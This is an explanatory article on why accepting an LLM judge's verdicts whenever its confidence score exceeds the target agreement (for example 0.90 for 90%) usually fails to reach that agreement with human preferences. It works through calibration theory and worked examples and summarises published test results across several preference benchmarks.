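# Why a judge's own confidence score fails as a cut-off for reaching a target agreement with humans

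## What does it mean to accept a judge's verdict only above a confidence cut-off?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text, usually the output of other language models. Most commonly, it receives a question and two candidate responses and answers with the letter of the one it judges better. Developers use these verdicts to rank models on leaderboards, compare a tuned model with the original, and produce preference data for training other models. They use them in place of human preferences, which cost far more to collect.

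Judges make mistakes, so a user may want to keep only some of their verdicts. One way to choose is with a confidence cut-off. Each verdict comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the user keeps the verdicts that score above the cut-off. The simplest version sets the cut-off equal to the agreement the user wants, for example 0.90 for 90% agreement with humans. This needs no human labels, but in tests against human preferences it has often missed its target.

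*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the example of a user who has a million pairs of model responses to evaluate, too many for people to label. The user doesn't need a verdict on every pair, but wants 90% of the verdicts they keep to match human preference. That 90% is the target agreement, written 1−α, where α is the share of kept verdicts that the user will allow to disagree with human preference, here 0.10.

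### What counts as matching a human

Jung and colleagues take the majority's choice as the human preference when several annotators have labelled the same pair, as in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Their data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, has only one person's choice for each pair, so that choice serves as the human preference.

What a 90% target demands depends on whether agreement is measured against the majority label or a single annotator. If seven people in ten prefer response A, a verdict for A always matches the majority label but matches a randomly chosen annotator only 70% of the time. On a dataset of only such pairs, no judge could be expected to reach 90% against single annotators. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of LLM judges in software engineering, points out that a judge's agreement with a pooled label is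 also hard to interpret without knowing how closely one human would agree with the rest of the panel.

Researchers often remove ties. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), for example, drops tied pairs so that every human label is either A or B. A judge that guessed at random would then agree with people half the time.

### Two kinds of confidence score

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the judge answers "A", the probability it gave to "A" can serve as its confidence score, which is called predictive probability. For a pair x, the score is c(x) = max p(y | x), the largest probability the judge gives to any label y. With only two labels whose probabilities sum to 1, the score ranges from 0.5 to 1.

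Software usually returns these probabilities as natural logarithms, which the user has to convert back. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a tutorial for Google's developers, gives the example of a model that classifies a restaurant comment as positive, negative or neutral. The model outputs "Neutral" with a log probability of −0.0214. Raising e to that power gives a probability of about 98%. The runner-up, "Positive", has a log probability of −4.8219, which converts to about 0.8%.

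The other common score is verbalized confidence, a number that the prompt asks the judge to write down and that the user takes as given. This works even when the provider returns only text. AWS's *Assessment Feature*, the documentation for a document-processing system from Amazon's cloud division, includes the full text of such a prompt. It asks a model to rate each item of data extracted from a document, such as the date on a bank statement. A score of 1.0 means clear and unambiguous evidence, 0.8 to 0.9 means strong evidence with minor uncertainty, and lower scores mean weaker evidence. The scale describes the evidence, and nothing in the prompt ties a score of 0.85 to being right 85% of the time.

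Predictive probability, similarly, measures how likely the model was to produce the letter "A" given its prompt, not how likely people are to choose A. The two probabilities might match, but confirming that requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones.

### Accepting, abstaining and what remains

The user accepts the verdict on a pair x if the judge's confidence c(x) is at least the cut-off λ. Otherwise the judge abstains, and the user sends the pair to a person or a stronger model, or drops it from the evaluation.

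Coverage is the share of all items whose verdict the user accepts, and disagreement risk is the share of those accepted verdicts that differ from the human label. If the user with a million pairs accepts 800,000 verdicts, and 80,000 of them differ from the human label, coverage is 80% and disagreement risk is 10%. Agreement is then 90%, exactly the target. The 200,000 pairs on which the judge abstained don't affect that figure, however badly the judge would have done on them.

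Badshah and colleagues use the same arrangement but call disagreement risk the false discovery rate, a term from statistics. They also score uncertainty rather than confidence, so they accept a verdict when its score is at or below the threshold.

Raising the cut-off λ cannot increase coverage, but it should raise agreement if verdicts with higher scores are more likely to match people's. Neither coverage nor agreement is enough on its own to show whether a judge is useful. A judge that accepts only a hundred pairs out of a million is of little use for the job even if it gets nearly all of them right, and so is one that accepts nearly everything at 75% agreement.

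### Setting the cut-off equal to the target

The user still has to choose λ. Jung and colleagues give the name heuristic selection to the rule at issue here:

Accept the verdict on x if c(x) ≥ 1−α; otherwise abstain.

For a target of 90% agreement, α is 0.10 and the cut-off is 0.90. For a target of 85%, the cut-off is 0.85. Jung and colleagues use this rule as a baseline and state that it assumes the scores are perfectly calibrated. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) defines the rule the same way. Badshah and colleagues test a version called heuristic thresholding, which uses predictive probability as the score.

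Using the target agreement as the cut-off is appealing because the judge's confidence score looks like a probability. If a verdict has a 90% chance of matching the human label, a user with a 90% target should seemingly accept it. The user can set the cut-off before seeing any data, and can change the target by changing one number. Nobody has to recruit annotators, write instructions for them or settle their disagreements. Avoiding this work matters more than reducing the number of labels, since Jung and colleagues use only 500 human-labelled items to choose a cut-off for their own method in their main experiments. That is very few compared with a million pairs, but a team that adopted an LLM judge to avoid human labelling may have no annotators to label them.

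### What the rule assumes about the scores

Scores are perfectly calibrated if each score equals the share of verdicts with that score that match the human label. For example, 800 of 1,000 verdicts with a score of 0.80 would match, as would 950 of 1,000 with a score of 0.95.

Real scores depart from this, and researchers usually measure the gap with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into bins by score, take the absolute difference between mean score and agreement in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose one bin holds 600 verdicts with a mean score of 0.95 and 80% agreement, a difference of 0.15, and the only other bin holds 400 verdicts with a mean score of 0.70 and 65% agreement, a difference of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

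ECE uses absolute differences, so it cannot distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. The overconfidence gap is the mean score minus the actual agreement over a stated set of items, so it is positive when scores are too high on average and negative when they are too low. In the example, the mean score is 0.85 and overall agreement is 74%, so the gap is 0.11, the same as the ECE. If agreement in the smaller bin had been 75% instead of 65%, the ECE would still have been 0.11, but the gap would have been 0.07.

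A score can also be useful for ranking verdicts, whatever its actual values. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. If two correct verdicts have scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.6, the correct verdict has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a correct verdict with a wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

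Halving all four scores leaves their order and the AUROC of 0.75 unchanged, but a cut-off of 0.90 or even 0.50 would then accept nothing. Heuristic selection compares the score with a fixed number, so it depends on the level of the scores as well as their order.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

The literature uses "calibration" in two senses. In the sense just defined, scores are calibrated if they match observed agreement. In the other sense, calibrating means choosing a cut-off using labelled data. The user takes a set of items with human labels, called a calibration set, tries different values of λ on it, and picks one at which the accepted verdicts agree with people often enough. For a target of 90%, the chosen value might be 0.97 or 0.74. This value no longer has to be meaningful as a probability, and choosing it doesn't change how well calibrated the scores are in the first sense.

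*RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of language models that label radiology reports, uses both threshold search and calibration. To decide which labels to accept without human review, it searches a labelled validation set for the lowest confidence thresholds that reach a desired match with the reference labels. This search leaves the scores unchanged. As a separate check on overconfidence, the study applies isotonic calibration, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed accuracy and replaces each score with its value on the curve. Heuristic selection uses neither procedure and assumes that the raw score needs no correction.

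### Reaching the target on average, or reliably

A rule might reach 90% agreement on one sample of items and miss it on another. To see how often this happens, Jung and colleagues randomly split their data into a calibration set and a test set, apply each method, and repeat this 1,000 times. The guarantee success rate is the share of these runs in which agreement on the accepted test items reaches the target.

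The guarantee success rate is different from average agreement. If a rule achieves 93% agreement in five of ten runs and 89% in the other five, its average is 91%, above a target of 90%, but its guarantee success rate is only 50%. A rule that achieves 89.9% in every run has a success rate of zero, even though it misses the target by only 0.1 percentage points. The success rate measures how often a rule misses the target but not by how much, so a report should also give average agreement or disagreement risk.

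The user with a million pairs will run the evaluation only once, so how often the rule works matters at least as much as its average agreement. A user can ask for 90% agreement and separately ask that the method deliver it in at least 90% of runs. Jung and colleagues call the permitted share of failed runs δ and set it to 0.1 in their experiments. Heuristic selection has a setting for α but none for δ.

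### Fixed cut-offs in practice

Google Cloud's *Run AutoSxS pipeline to perform pairwise model-based evaluation* describes a commercial judge much like the one in the million-pair job. For each pair, the judge returns the better response, an explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the user supplies human preferences, the tool also reports how often its verdicts match them. Without those preferences, it reports only how often each model won, so the user has a confidence score for every verdict but no measure of agreement with humans.

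Dong's tutorial comes closest to heuristic selection. For critical applications, it suggests accepting a classification only if the model's confidence exceeds a level "like 90%", and it includes a function that converts the log probability to a confidence score and compares it with the cut-off. None of this uses labelled data. The task is classification rather than a choice between two responses, but the score determines acceptance in the same way.

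Some product guides present the cut-off as a setting to adjust rather than as an accuracy rate. AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review* describes a system that sends extracted data to a human reviewer when confidence is below a threshold. It recommends starting at 0.8 and adjusting the threshold to suit the user's accuracy needs. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, the guide to a tool that checks a model's claims against reference documents, recommends starting at 0.7 and moving towards 0.8 or 0.9 for fewer borderline warnings.

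Box, a company that stores and processes business documents, tells users of its extraction tool that a score of 0.875 means a roughly 87.5% chance that the extracted value is correct. The tool produces this score by asking a model several times and measuring how consistent the answers are. Box still recommends that customers validate their thresholds on their own types of document, which requires knowing the right answers for some of those documents.

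Researchers who combine human and machine annotation follow the same pattern. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which concerns historical documents, describes confidence-based review as the dominant hybrid strategy, in which the model labels everything and its confidence determines which items people check. That strategy does not specify how to set the cut-off. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed system that accepts a model's label on a video only when the predicted probability of a violation is very high or very low, and gives the rest to human annotators. The study tried many combinations of these two limits and compared the quality of the resulting labels with that of purely manual work.

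## Would the rule reach its target if the judge were perfectly calibrated?

If a judge's scores were perfectly calibrated, the verdicts that heuristic selection accepts would, on average, match the human label at least as often as the user asked, and usually more often. A short calculation shows this and also gives the amount of overconfidence at which the rule begins to miss its target.

### Agreement, mean score and the overconfidence gap

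Let S be the confidence score of a verdict, and let m(S) be the share of verdicts with that score that match the human label. A judge is perfectly calibrated if m(S) = S at every score it gives. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition for probability forecasts in general, such as an 80% forecast of severe weather.

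At any one score, the judge's overconfidence is S − m(S). If verdicts with a score of 0.95 match people 85% of the time, that score is 0.10 too high. Agreement among the accepted verdicts is the average of m(S) over them, and m(S) equals S minus the overconfidence at S. Averaging both parts over the accepted verdicts gives

agreement = mean score − overconfidence gap.

This follows from the definition of the overconfidence gap, so it holds for every judge. The gap is also the average of the calibration errors at the individual scores. If the judge is perfectly calibrated, each of those errors is zero, so the gap over the accepted verdicts is zero wherever the user puts the cut-off, and expected agreement equals the mean accepted score. Heuristic selection accepts only scores of 1−α or more, so expected agreement is at least 1−α.

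*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) proves a mirror image of this identity. In one case, a model scores how likely each input is to be harmful, and the system allows every input that scores below a cut-off τ. The risk, defined as the share of allowed inputs that are harmful, equals the mean score of the allowed inputs plus the average amount by which the true rate of harm exceeds the score.

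The paper's setting maps onto an LLM judge if "harmful" means "different from the human label" and the paper's score is replaced by 1−S, the chance of a wrong verdict implied by the judge's score. Allowing inputs with low scores then becomes accepting verdicts with high confidence, and τ becomes α. In the paper, exact calibration keeps the risk at or below τ, so for the judge, perfect calibration keeps disagreement risk at or below α.

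If the scores are too high, the rule can still absorb some of the error, because the mean accepted score normally lies above the cut-off. This distance is the slack:

slack = mean accepted score − (1−α).

Expected agreement falls below the target exactly when the gap is larger than the slack. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the slack cannot exceed α. Expected agreement therefore always falls below a 90% target if the gap on the accepted verdicts is more than 10 percentage points, and below a 95% target if it is more than 5.

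### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a user wants 90% agreement and sets the cut-off at 0.90. The judge scores 1,000 pairs using only three different values. The table shows how many verdicts would match the human label if the scores were perfectly calibrated, and how many would match if the two higher scores were too high.

| Score | Pairs | Accepted at 0.90? | Matches if calibrated | Matches if overconfident |
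|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 700 | Yes | 679 | 574 |
| 0.93 | 200 | Yes | 186 | 150 |
| 0.60 | 100 | No | 60 | 60 |

In both cases the user accepts 900 verdicts, a coverage of 90%, with a mean score of 0.961 and a slack of 6.1 percentage points. If the scores are calibrated, 865 of the 900 verdicts (96.1%) match.

In the overconfident case, verdicts scored 0.97 match 82% of the time and those scored 0.93 match 75% of the time, so 724 of the 900 match, or 80.4%. The gap is 15.7 points, 9.6 more than the slack, so agreement is 9.6 points below the target. Coverage is unchanged because it depends only on the scores.

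Whether the rule works also depends on the target. With the same overconfident judge and a target of 80%, the cut-off of 0.80 accepts the same 900 verdicts. The gap is still 15.7 points, but the slack is now 16.1, so the rule just succeeds, with 80.4% agreement. With a target of 95%, the rule accepts only the 700 verdicts at 0.97. The slack is then 2 points and the gap is 15, so agreement is 82%, 13 points short of the target. Raising the target by 15 points raises agreement by only 1.6 points.

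### How far the scores can be from perfect

The rule can reach its target without perfect calibration. If the verdicts at 0.97 and those at 0.93 all matched people 91% of the time, both scores would be too high, but average confidence would exceed agreement by only 5.1 points. That is within the slack of 6.1, so the rule would still reach its target. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If the 700 verdicts at 0.97 matched 95% of the time and the 200 at 0.93 always matched, the total would be 865 of 900, the same as under perfect calibration.

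A user who knows only the size of the calibration error, and not its direction, can still put a limit on the damage. Messoudi and Mansar derive such a bound from their identity. In the terms used here,

disagreement risk ≤ α + (average calibration error from accepted verdicts ÷ coverage).

The average in brackets covers all the items. Each accepted verdict contributes the absolute difference between score and agreement, and each abstention contributes zero. In the overconfident example, the 700 verdicts at 0.97 are each 0.15 too high and the 200 at 0.93 are each 0.18 too high, which averages to 0.141 over the 1,000 pairs. Dividing by the coverage of 0.90 gives 0.157. The bound on disagreement is therefore 25.7%, while the actual figure is 19.6%. The slack of 6.1 points arises because the bound treats every accepted score as if it were exactly at the cut-off.

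Dividing by coverage matters most when the judge accepts few items. If the average error is 0.02 and coverage is 90%, disagreement can exceed α by at most 2.2 percentage points. At 10% coverage, the same average error means disagreement can exceed α by up to 20 points, because all of the error may come from the accepted items.

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure better suited to this use of a cut-off. For every possible interval of scores, they add up the signed errors of the items within it and divide by the total number of items. Their Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest of these results in absolute value. The scores from λ to 1 form one such interval, so the gap over the accepted verdicts can be no larger than the Cutoff Calibration Error divided by coverage.

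The Cutoff Calibration Error is never larger than the ECE, because errors of opposite sign within an interval cancel. In the example where the errors cancelled, if the lowest group is calibrated, the ECE is 0.028 and the Cutoff Calibration Error is 0.014. Rossellini and colleagues also prove that the Cutoff Calibration Error can be estimated reliably from a sample, whereas the exact ECE, computed without bins, often cannot. The sample must include the true outcomes, which for an LLM judge are human labels.

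Scores can be very close to calibrated and still make the rule miss its target. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, a judge gives every verdict a score of 0.75 and matches people on 75% of pairs. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, so with a target of 75% the rule accepts every verdict and reaches the target. If each score shifts by 0.001, so that correct verdicts get 0.749 and wrong ones get 0.751, the rule accepts only the wrong verdicts, and agreement drops from 75% to zero. Such a judge is contrived, but it shows why the errors that matter are the gaps between each score and the agreement at that score, not the distance to some other set of scores that is calibrated.

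The judge that always gives 0.75 is also useless for a target of 90%, because the rule accepts none of its verdicts. Perfect calibration guarantees that any verdicts the rule accepts will reach the target agreement, but not that the rule will accept any.

### Why the rule is too strict for a calibrated judge

In the calibrated version of the 1,000 pairs, the rule excludes 100 pairs unnecessarily. If the user accepted those too, another 60 verdicts would match the human ones, for a total of 925 out of 1,000. The user would then have a verdict on every pair, and agreement would be 92.5%, still above the target.

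The target of 90% applies to the accepted verdicts as a group. Heuristic selection applies it to each verdict separately, so it rejects a verdict with a 60% chance of matching even when hundreds of others at 97% would keep the group's average above 90%. Messoudi and Mansar found this with one well-calibrated model, whose risk under the fixed cut-off was 3.3% against a limit of 15%.

A user who believed the scores were calibrated could do better without any labels. They would accept verdicts from the highest score down for as long as the mean score of the accepted verdicts stayed at 0.90 or more.

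*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves the general version of this. For a classifier that may abstain, the goal is to accept as many items as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted items at or below a target α. The best strategy is to accept the items with the lowest chance of error, up to a limit of α + b, where b is never negative. In terms of confidence, the best cut-off is 1−α−b. It is therefore never higher than the cut-off in heuristic selection, and it is lower whenever more items can be accepted without exceeding the target error rate.

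The value of b depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the judge had given a score of 0.60 to 300 pairs instead of 100. The 900 higher-scoring verdicts yield 865 expected matches, 55 more than the 810 required for the 90% target. Each verdict at 0.60 falls 0.30 short of the target, so the surplus is enough to include only 183 of the 300. No cut-off can separate those 183 from the rest, because all 300 have the same score. Franc and colleagues' solution is to accept each tied verdict at random with a fixed probability, here about 61%.

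Using up the slack is risky because the scores may be wrong. In the overconfident version of the original example, accepting all 1,000 pairs lowers agreement from 80.4% to 78.4%. A user who lowers the cut-off until the mean accepted score is exactly 0.90 has no slack left, so any positive gap causes a miss. Heuristic selection is stricter, which wastes coverage when the judge is calibrated but gives some protection against mild overconfidence.

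### The problem a fixed cut-off does solve

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analyses a problem for which a fixed cut-off on the probability of being right is the best possible rule. Each error and each abstention carries a penalty, and the user wants to minimise the total penalty rather than reach a target error rate.

If a verdict has probability p of being right, an error costs 1 and a correct verdict costs nothing, then accepting the verdict has an expected cost of 1−p. Abstaining has a fixed cost t. The user should accept when 1−p is at most t, that is, when p is at least 1−t. Chow gives t in terms of the three costs as

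t = (cost of abstaining − cost of a correct verdict) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct verdict).

Suppose a wrong verdict costs a company $5 and a human label costs $0.50. Then t is 0.10 and the cut-off is 0.90, the same cut-off that heuristic selection gives for a 90% target. In the calibrated example, this cut-off gives 35 expected errors and 100 human labels, which cost $225 in total. Accepting all 1,000 verdicts gives 75 expected errors, which cost $375. The company should therefore send the 100 doubtful pairs to people, even though accepting the judge's verdicts on them would still give 92.5% agreement.

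If a human label cost $2.50 instead, t would be 0.50. Accepting everything would still cost $375, while sending the 100 pairs to people would cost $425. With two labels, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a user should never abstain if abstaining costs more than half as much as an error.

In Chow's problem, the user can decide on each pair separately. A target for agreement links the decisions, because accepting a very reliable verdict can let the user accept a doubtful one and still meet the target. Franc and colleagues show that in both problems the user should accept the items whose chance of error is below a limit. That limit is the cost of abstaining in Chow's problem, and the target error rate plus b when the user wants the greatest coverage at a given error rate. They also treat the case of a user who must cover a fixed share of items, for instance because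 annotators have time for only 100,000 pairs out of a million. That user accepts the 900,000 verdicts with the lowest chance of error.

Heuristic selection has the form of Chow's rule, but with the tolerated share of disagreements in place of the cost of abstaining. A user who knows the relevant costs may find the result sensible, but one who wants 90% agreement and as many verdicts as possible has no reason to use 0.90 as the cut-off, even with a perfectly calibrated judge.

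Chow's rule also assumes that the user knows the true probability for each item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off the probability falls. If the cost of abstaining is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An error in the probability therefore matters only if it moves the probability across the cut-off.

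*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) illustrates the effect of such errors with a classifier whose probabilities are too high for one class and too low for the other where the classes overlap. A single cut-off then accepts items of the first class that it should reject and rejects items of the second that it should accept. Moving the cut-off improves the results for one class but worsens them for the other, so no single value gives the best result. A judge that favoured whichever response came first could have the same problem, with scores too high for "A" and too low for "B".

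Fumera and colleagues propose a separate cut-off for each class. They tested this on optical and radar images of farmland with five types of land cover. At every rejection rate up to 20%, separate cut-offs gave higher accuracy on the accepted items than a single cut-off. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs on the same test data they used to measure accuracy. Five cut-offs can fit a given set of data more closely than one, so the improvement on new images may be smaller.

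### Why the scores alone cannot confirm the result

Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated solely from how the share of rejected items changes with the cut-off. This was useful because finding errors usually required human inspection, while a machine could count its own rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write the same result as a sum over accepted items of one minus the probability of being right, which is the earlier identity with the gap set to zero. For the 1,000 pairs, this sum gives 35 errors, which is 3.5% of all pairs and 3.9% of the accepted ones.

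But a user would get the same 3.9% in the overconfident case, where the actual disagreement is 19.6%. The judge gives the same scores to the same number of pairs in both cases and only the human labels differ, so the user cannot distinguish the cases from the scores alone.

Chow saw that this could be used to check the assumed probabilities. A designer could use them to calculate the error rate at each rejection rate, then compare it with the rate measured on labelled data. A mismatch would show that the assumptions were wrong. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of optimum error-reject functions*, described tests of a model's validity that need no labels. These check whether the observations fit the distribution that the model predicts, so they suit a designer who has a full statistical model of the data. An LLM judge supplies a score for each pair but no prediction of how its scores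 should be distributed, so there is nothing to compare them with.

### How often a correct rule falls short

All these results concern expected agreement, but agreement in any particular test also varies by chance. Suppose a rule accepts 900 verdicts and each has exactly a 90% chance of matching the human label. The expected number of matches is 810, with a standard deviation of √(900 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 9, or one percentage point. In about 47% of such tests, fewer than 810 verdicts will match and agreement will miss a 90% target. The guarantee success rate, which is the share of tests in which agreement reaches the target, would be only about 53%, even though the rule is exactly right on average.

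Jung and colleagues included a baseline close to this situation. For GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, they used the calibration set to find the lowest cut-off at which measured disagreement was still below α, which leaves almost no margin. This cut-off reached the 90% target in 47.5% of runs on TL;DR and the 85% target in 54.4% of runs on the Chatbot Arena data. Chance affected the choice of cut-off as well as the agreement measured with it, because the cut-off came from a sample of only 500 items.

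A rule that accepts 900 verdicts needs a true agreement of about 91.2% to reach 90% in nine tests out of ten. With only 100 accepted verdicts, it needs about 93%. Methods that choose the cut-off with a confidence bound on the risk build in such a margin. With heuristic selection and a calibrated judge, the slack between expected agreement and the target can provide it instead. In the calibrated example, expected agreement of 96.1% is more than nine standard deviations above the target, so the rule would practically never fail.

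The user with a million pairs might accept 900,000 verdicts, which would make the standard deviation only 0.03 percentage points. A rule with a true agreement of exactly 90% would still fall short about half the time, but by so little that hardly anyone would care.

Overconfidence causes much larger misses than chance variation does. In the overconfident example, agreement is 9.6 points below the target, which is more than seven standard deviations with 900 accepted verdicts. Accepting more pairs of the same kind would reduce the chance variation but not the 9.6-point shortfall.

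## What happened when the rule was tested against human preferences?

Three studies have tested heuristic selection on pairs of responses that people had already compared. Two together report 14 success rates, none above 42%. The third reports average disagreement for 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the rule kept disagreement within its limit in only one. In 25 of these 26 results, the rule accepted more than 70% of the pairs.

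### How the studies ran their tests

Jung and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo as the judge and set the target agreement with humans at 90% for TL;DR, 85% for 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, and 80% for Auto-J, a small benchmark for testing LLM judges. In each of the 1,000 random splits, they set aside 500 labelled pairs (392 for Auto-J) for the competing methods that choose a cut-off from labels.

The rule was also tested on a cascade, a chain of judges that starts with the cheapest. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, judges every pair first. If its confidence score is below the cut-off, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo. If that score is also too low, the pair goes to GPT-4-turbo. The cascade abstains only when all three scores are below the cut-off. These models are several generations old, so their results are now mostly of historical interest.

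*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), repeats the 1,000-split design with newer models and an 85% target throughout. It again uses Chatbot Arena and TL;DR, and it also uses AlpacaEval, which contains responses to general instructions, and HH-RLHF, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses.

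Badshah and colleagues, also at ICML 2026, tested four open-weight judges: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They sampled 2,000 untied pairs each from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and RewardBench. MT-Bench tests how well assistants follow instructions over several turns, and RewardBench combines preference data from many sources.

They prompted the judge to answer A or B with no explanation, so that they could read its probabilities directly from the first token. The confidence score was predictive probability, with the probabilities of "A" and "B" rescaled to sum to 1, and the target agreement with humans was 90%. They split each benchmark in half at random 1,000 times and reported average coverage and disagreement risk on the test halves.

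### How often the rule reached its target

The table gives the coverage and guarantee success rate that Jung and colleagues reported for each dataset.

| Dataset | Target | Coverage, GPT-4-turbo alone | Success rate, GPT-4-turbo alone | Coverage, cascade | Success rate, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% | 79.7% | 0.3% |
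| Auto-J | 80% | 72.0% | 2.4% | 84.4% | 0.8% |

On Chatbot Arena, the rule was almost certain to miss the 85% target because it accepted 95.2% of the verdicts. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 77.8% to 78.5% of all the Arena pairs, depending on the prompt. Even if every verdict the rule rejected had been wrong, agreement on the accepted pairs would have been at most 78.5 ÷ 0.952 = 82.5%. If half the rejected verdicts had been right, as expected from guessing, agreement would have been about 80%.

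On Auto-J the rule rejected far more pairs, so reaching the target was arithmetically possible. But GPT-4-turbo matched the human label on only 63.2% of all pairs, which Jung and colleagues suggest may be because the dataset includes ties. To reach 80% agreement on the 72% of pairs that the rule accepted, the scores would have had to separate right from wrong verdicts so well that the judge matched the human label on only 20% of the rejected pairs.

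The cascade reached its target in fewer than 1% of runs on every dataset. The rule accepts a cheap judge's verdict whenever that judge's own score is high enough, without sending the pair to a stronger judge. Mistral-7B supplied 59.6% of the accepted verdicts on TL;DR and 57.1% on Chatbot Arena. On TL;DR, it agreed with people on only 66% to 70% of all pairs, compared with 76% to 79% for GPT-4-turbo. A cascade that starts with a weaker judge therefore depends even more on that judge's scores being accurate.

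The newer models did better on some datasets, but still not reliably. For each dataset, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* lists two results for heuristic selection, one beside each of two cascades. One cascade runs from Llama3-8B through Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the other from Mistral-7B through Llama3-70B to the same final model.

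| Dataset (target 85%) | Coverage, listed with Llama3-8B cascade | Success rate | Coverage, listed with Mistral-7B cascade | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 74.5% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.4% | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 88.4% | 36.1% | 94.3% | 12.6% |
| TL;DR | 71.2% | 31.8% | 82.6% | 12.7% |

On AlpacaEval and HH-RLHF, the rule missed its target in every run, even though it abstained on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the pairs. On the other two datasets, success rates were lower where coverage was higher. Even under the best of these conditions, a single run had only about a one in three chance of reaching the target agreement.

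### How far agreement fell below the target

Success rates don't measure how far disagreement exceeded the 10% limit when the rule failed. The table uses results from Badshah and colleagues to compare disagreement on all pairs, when the judge never abstains, with disagreement on the pairs that the rule accepted.

| Benchmark | Judge | Coverage | Disagreement, all pairs | Disagreement, accepted pairs |
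|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% | 26.9% | 25.1% |
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-14B | 95.3% | 24.8% | 23.1% |
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5-32B | 93.3% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 80.9% | 24.5% | 18.4% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5-32B | 96.4% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| RewardBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 84.5% | 13.4% | 9.4% |
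| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 24.9% | 22.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5-14B | 95.8% | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen2.5-32B | 93.7% | 21.9% | 20.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.5% | 19.8% | 14.5% |

On MT-Bench, a user who asked for 90% agreement would have got between 74.9% and 81.6%. Disagreement on the accepted pairs was about twice the limit or more in seven of the 12 results. Only Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench stayed within the limit.

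The rule improved agreement in every case, but usually by very little. Compared with accepting everything, disagreement fell by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points for the three Qwen judges and by 4.0 to 6.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

Llama-3.1-70B disagreed with the human label on 245 of every 1,000 MT-Bench pairs. The rule accepted 809 of the 1,000 verdicts, including about 149 of the wrong ones. About half of the 191 rejected verdicts were wrong, which is no better than guessing, so most of the rejections were justified. But the rule still accepted about 60% of the judge's errors. By the same calculation, it accepted between 78% and 90% of the Qwen judges' errors.

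### Why success rates and average disagreement are not comparable

The rule's 0.1% success rate and 14.5% disagreement on Chatbot Arena are not directly comparable, because the success rate measures how often the rule met its target and the disagreement shows how far it fell short.

When Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo judge every Chatbot Arena pair without abstaining, its average agreement with humans was 77.8%. Agreement reached the 80% target in 13.9% of runs and the 85% target in none.

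The averages from Badshah and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often runs stayed within the limit. Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with people on 10.3% of the accepted RewardBench pairs, and each test half contains about 964 accepted pairs. If the halves were fresh samples, disagreement would vary between them with a standard deviation of √(0.103 × 0.897 ÷ 964), or about 1 percentage point. Because each half comes from the same 2,000 pairs, the standard deviation is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it to about 0.7 points. The average is 0.3 points over the limit, so roughly a third of the runs should have stayed within it.

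For Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench, the only result that met its target on average, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 80%. That is below the 90% that Jung and colleagues require of their own method. The other ten results would have success rates of practically zero, so a table of success rates would not distinguish Qwen2.5-14B on RewardBench, which missed its target by 4 points, from Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, which missed by 15.

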